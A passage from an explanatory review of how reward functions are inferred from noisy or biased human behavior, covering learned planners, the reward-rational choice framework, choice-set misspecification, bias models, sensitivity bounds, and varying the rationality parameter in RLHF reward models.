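| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Network, started near-optimal, no known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
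| Network, assuming optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

The four network rows differ only in how the researchers trained the network, so comparing them shows how much learning the planner helps. The learned planner scored about 10 points higher than the Boltzmann assumption and more than 20 points higher than the optimality assumption. Much of the gain over the Boltzmann assumption came from agents that were both noisy and tempted. For noisy naive discounters, the learned planner reached 98.5 percent and the Boltzmann assumption 77.3 percent. For noisy overconfident agents, the learned planner did slightly worse, at 79.2 percent against 84.1.

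The loss from using a network is clearest when the demonstrator is optimal. An exact planner's assumption is then correct, and it reached 98.1 percent, while the learned planner reached 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results support that for the agents without noise, since the exact planner did better on all six, including the five whose biases it did not model. One likely reason is that the scoring is lenient, because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square and stays there has revealed most of the information a planner needs.

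The conclusion reverses for noisy agents. When the agent's only fault was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner collected 8.7 percent of the maximum and the learned planner collected 91.4 percent. This low score pulled the exact planner's overall average down to 71.9 percent. Real people are noisy, so these agents are more relevant. The natural comparison would be an exact planner built for noisy agents, but Shah and colleagues do not report one.

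### What the observer has to know beforehand

When Shah and colleagues removed both the known rewards and the near-optimal starting point, the method earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum reward when it adjusted the planner and rewards together, and −3.9 percent when it adjusted them in turn. The impossibility result predicts this sort of failure. Yet after the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started near-optimal.

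Known goals prevent the collapse, but they are also an assumption. The Lunar Lander players were told to land between the flags, and the algorithm relied on their wanting to do so. If a player had wanted to crash instead, the algorithm would have wrongly inferred that the player held very strange beliefs about physics.

The method also assumes that a person's errors carry over from the known tasks to the new ones. That is plausible for nine landing sites in Lunar Lander, where the physics never changes, though the player's errors may change as they improve. Shah and colleagues call their own version of the assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. To learn about the smoker's cravings this way, an observer would need a task in which the smoker's real goal was beyond dispute and the temptation worked as it does with cigarettes.

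## Treating every kind of feedback as a noisy choice (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020)

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) keep the Boltzmann planner and apply it to more kinds of behavior, rather than learn how a person errs. People push robots out of the way, give them instructions and switch them off, and all of these acts are evidence about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues interpret each act as a noisy choice, so a single formula covers them all.

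### Choice sets and grounding

The observer has to specify two things. The choice set C contains the options that, by assumption, the person chose from. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a sequence of robot positions and actions. It is necessary because the reward function gives numbers to what the robot does, not to sentences or button presses. The probability of choosing option c is then

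P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could mean several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could show | That trajectory |
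| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or continue as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

Suppose a robot is about to take a shortcut that will knock over a vase. Continuing is worth −2 if the vase matters to its owner and +2 if it doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the vase switches the robot off with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and an owner who doesn't care does so with probability 0.12. If the robot starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to care or not, being switched off raises its belief that the vase matters to 0.88. With β = 0.1, the two switch-off probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so its belief rises only to 0.55.

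The choice set also affects how a robot should read instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the robot can infer this if the choice set it assumes for the person includes "Stand still."

### Deriving the formula from satisficing

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. They suppose that a person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε:

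Σ P(c) × r(ψ(c)) = max r(ψ(c)) − ε

Many sets of probabilities satisfy this equation. They pick the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), because it adds the least information beyond the size of the average error. Maximizing the entropy under this constraint, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

−ln P(c) − 1 + β × r(ψ(c)) + λ = 0

where β and λ are the multipliers for the two constraints. Solving for P(c) gives the Boltzmann formula, with a larger ε corresponding to a smaller β. An owner who cares about the vase loses 0.24 on average if β = 1 and 0.90 if β = 0.1. Choosing at random would lose 1.

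This argument applies to an observer who knows how much reward a person loses through mistakes but nothing about the mistakes themselves. It doesn't show that human error is noise. An observer who knows that a smoker has cravings has more information, and the highest-entropy probabilities consistent with that information would generally be different.

### Combining kinds of feedback

To combine several pieces of feedback, the observer multiplies their probabilities:

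P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each piece of feedback can have its own choice set, grounding function and β. Suppose the owner switches the robot off, with β = 1. Later the owner compares the same two outcomes on a confusing screen, with β = 0.1, and again prefers stopping. The odds that the vase matters are then e² × e^0.2, or about 9 to 1.

A robot can also use the formula to choose which type of feedback to ask for next, picking the one that should narrow its beliefs the most. Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated people on eight grids, four for learning and four for testing. Demonstrations helped most early on and comparisons helped most later. A demonstration is evidence against every reward function that would have favored another route. A comparison covers only two routes, but the robot can choose them to resolve its remaining uncertainty.

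*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) found a similar pattern. Demonstrations narrowed the range of possible reward functions most when there were five pieces of feedback of each type, but comparisons narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited. Both results assume that people make no mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low. Someone who acts almost at random can demonstrate any of a huge number of uninformative routes, whereas a comparison can leave those routes out. Asking for demonstrations first is therefore a poor rule for people who find them hard to give.

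Multiplying the probabilities also ignores the person's choice of which type of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice. They model it with the same formula:

P(type i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward from giving feedback of type i)

Here β₀ measures how well the person chooses the type of feedback. In Jeon and colleagues' simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every possible correction led through lava, switching off was stronger evidence that lava was bad. Correcting the robot instead of switching it off showed that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that took the meta-choice into account inferred better reward functions, but they did badly when people picked the type at random. Jeon and colleagues advise against taking the meta-choice into account for people who seem poor at choosing between types.

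### When the choice set is wrong

Suppose the vase's owner is in another room and can't reach the robot's off switch. If the robot assumes the owner could have switched it off, it will treat their silence as permission, and with β = 1 its belief that the vase matters will fall from 0.5 to 0.12. But the owner had only one option, so their silence is not evidence about whether the vase matters.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

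Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. They varied the person's real options and the robot's assumptions about them, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch. They calculated how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, but the average loss was 0.228 when the robot assumed too many options, including a better one that the person didn't have. When the robot also left out some of the person's real options, the average was 2.059 and the worst case was 24.7.

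The worst cases occurred when the person had only bad routes available but the robot's assumed choice set included better ones. If the demonstrated route was the worst in that set, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward function. For example, it might infer that a person forced to cross lava was trying to touch as much of it as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a larger assumed choice set, since it is more likely to contain the poor options that the person rejected. That would not help the peanut shopper, because the robot's assumed choice set is already too large. The shopper noticed only one bag, so they did not reject a worse one.

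### When people are biased rather than noisy

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, test what happens when the choice set is right but the person's errors are systematic. They start from the Bellman equation for a perfect planner,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

and produce eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part at a time.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behavior |
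|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Replace it with a Boltzmann-weighted average | Noisy choices |
| Probabilities P | Make outcomes seem more or less certain, or good outcomes more or less likely | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Move it toward the larger of the two | Attention to the most intense moment |
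| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

They ran these planners in 20 random environments, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, −ln P(true reward function), where lower is better. An observer that assigns equal probability to all 64 reward functions scores ln 64, or 4.16.

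An observer that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than one that kept its prior, because it became confident in the wrong reward function. For example, a short-sighted person might take a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a limited number of planning steps, did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This supports Evans and colleagues' strategy of specifying a few biases and estimating their strength. Chan and colleagues computed each planner exactly, so their comparison also avoids the loss of accuracy caused by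 Shah and colleagues' use of a neural network.

When the observer knew both the type and the strength of the bias, biased people could reveal more about their reward functions than rational people. With 30 steps of behavior, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Rational people often act the same way under many different reward functions. For example, a rational person choosing between a reward of 1 and nothing always takes the reward, and does the same if the reward is 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell how much they want it.

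Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued keeping up speed, and the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned. Before watching the driver, the observer had a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.383, so the observer learned almost nothing, because the driver merged almost the same way under all four reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four possibilities to two. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead and cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

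This study used simulated people, not real ones. Only an observer with a precise model of the bias can get the extra information.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This person's behavior differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

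Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action's probability has a single peak as the parameters vary, and falls away at some minimum rate on either side. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average model error

where c measures how sharply the probability falls away. Model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions match the person's behavior exactly. Halving the model error halves the bound.

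The bound is less reassuring for someone like the smoker. If abstaining is really worth 2.2 more, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts smoking on one day in ten, but the smoker smokes on nine. The divergence is about 1.76, which is not small, and an observer can't calculate it without knowing the true reward function. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the reward function if the model were right, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

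In tests by Hong and colleagues, a smaller model error did go with a smaller reward error. One test used data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown part of the reward function was the landing pad's position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the imitation, the inferred position became more accurate. This is encouraging, but inferring one number is much easier than inferring what someone values in general.

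### Choosing β

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β separately for each type of feedback. They ask a person to pursue a known goal and find the β that makes the person's answers most probable. Like Reddy and colleagues' method, this relies on known goals, but it estimates only one number per type of feedback.

In simulations, setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the vase doesn't matter and its owner switches the robot off by mistake. With β = 0.1, the robot still assigns a probability of 0.45 to the vase not mattering. With β = 1 this falls to 0.12, and with β = 5 to less than 1 in 20,000. A low β makes the robot learn more slowly, but it also makes mistakes less misleading.

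Fitting β also improved the inferred rewards for simulated people who were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment, though the results were often still worse than those of an observer who knew the bias. It did not help with simulated optimists. In a study of seven real people, Ghosal and colleagues added slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what they inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to ask for.

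### Varying β in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and a language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually train the reward model using the choice formula, with the same β for every comparison.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a shared β is harmless because it only rescales the scores, but that differences in β between comparisons can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so β is 0.5 for that pair, but only 0.1 for A against B and 0.05 for A against C. People choose the better answer more than half the time in every pair. Yet the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A because B beats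 C more often than A does. As with the smoker's odds, more votes would not separate β from the difference in value.

Xing also analyzed 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena, and found more circular preferences than chance would explain if each model had a single score. The excess was small, and it could come from combining different voters and questions rather than from differences in attention.

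Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They ask a language model to act as a judge and estimate the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, then calculate

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The constant θ sets the level of suspicion at which β falls, and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the reward model.

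Their main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated the human feedback, with three votes for the biased answer for every vote for the unbiased one. With a fixed β, the biased answer gets the higher score. The unbiased answer scores higher only if the β for its votes is more than three times the β for the biased answer's votes.

| Training of the Mistral-7B language model | Unbiased answers |
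|---|---|
| None on these questions | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | About 1.7% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

When biased votes outnumbered the others five to one, varying β still produced 53.5 percent unbiased answers, compared with 1.8 percent for a fixed β. Training raised a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8 percent to 60.0 percent. On a smaller collection with only 21 test questions, the method reached 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for fixed values of β, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

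The method depends on the judge recognizing the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed β. For the four that it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. The judge also needed 20 labeled examples of each bias, because it sometimes consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. These results partly answer Armstrong's question of whether a few labeled examples of bias would be enough, but the test was an easy case because researchers could say in advance which answers were unbiased. They can seldom do that for what a person wants from life.
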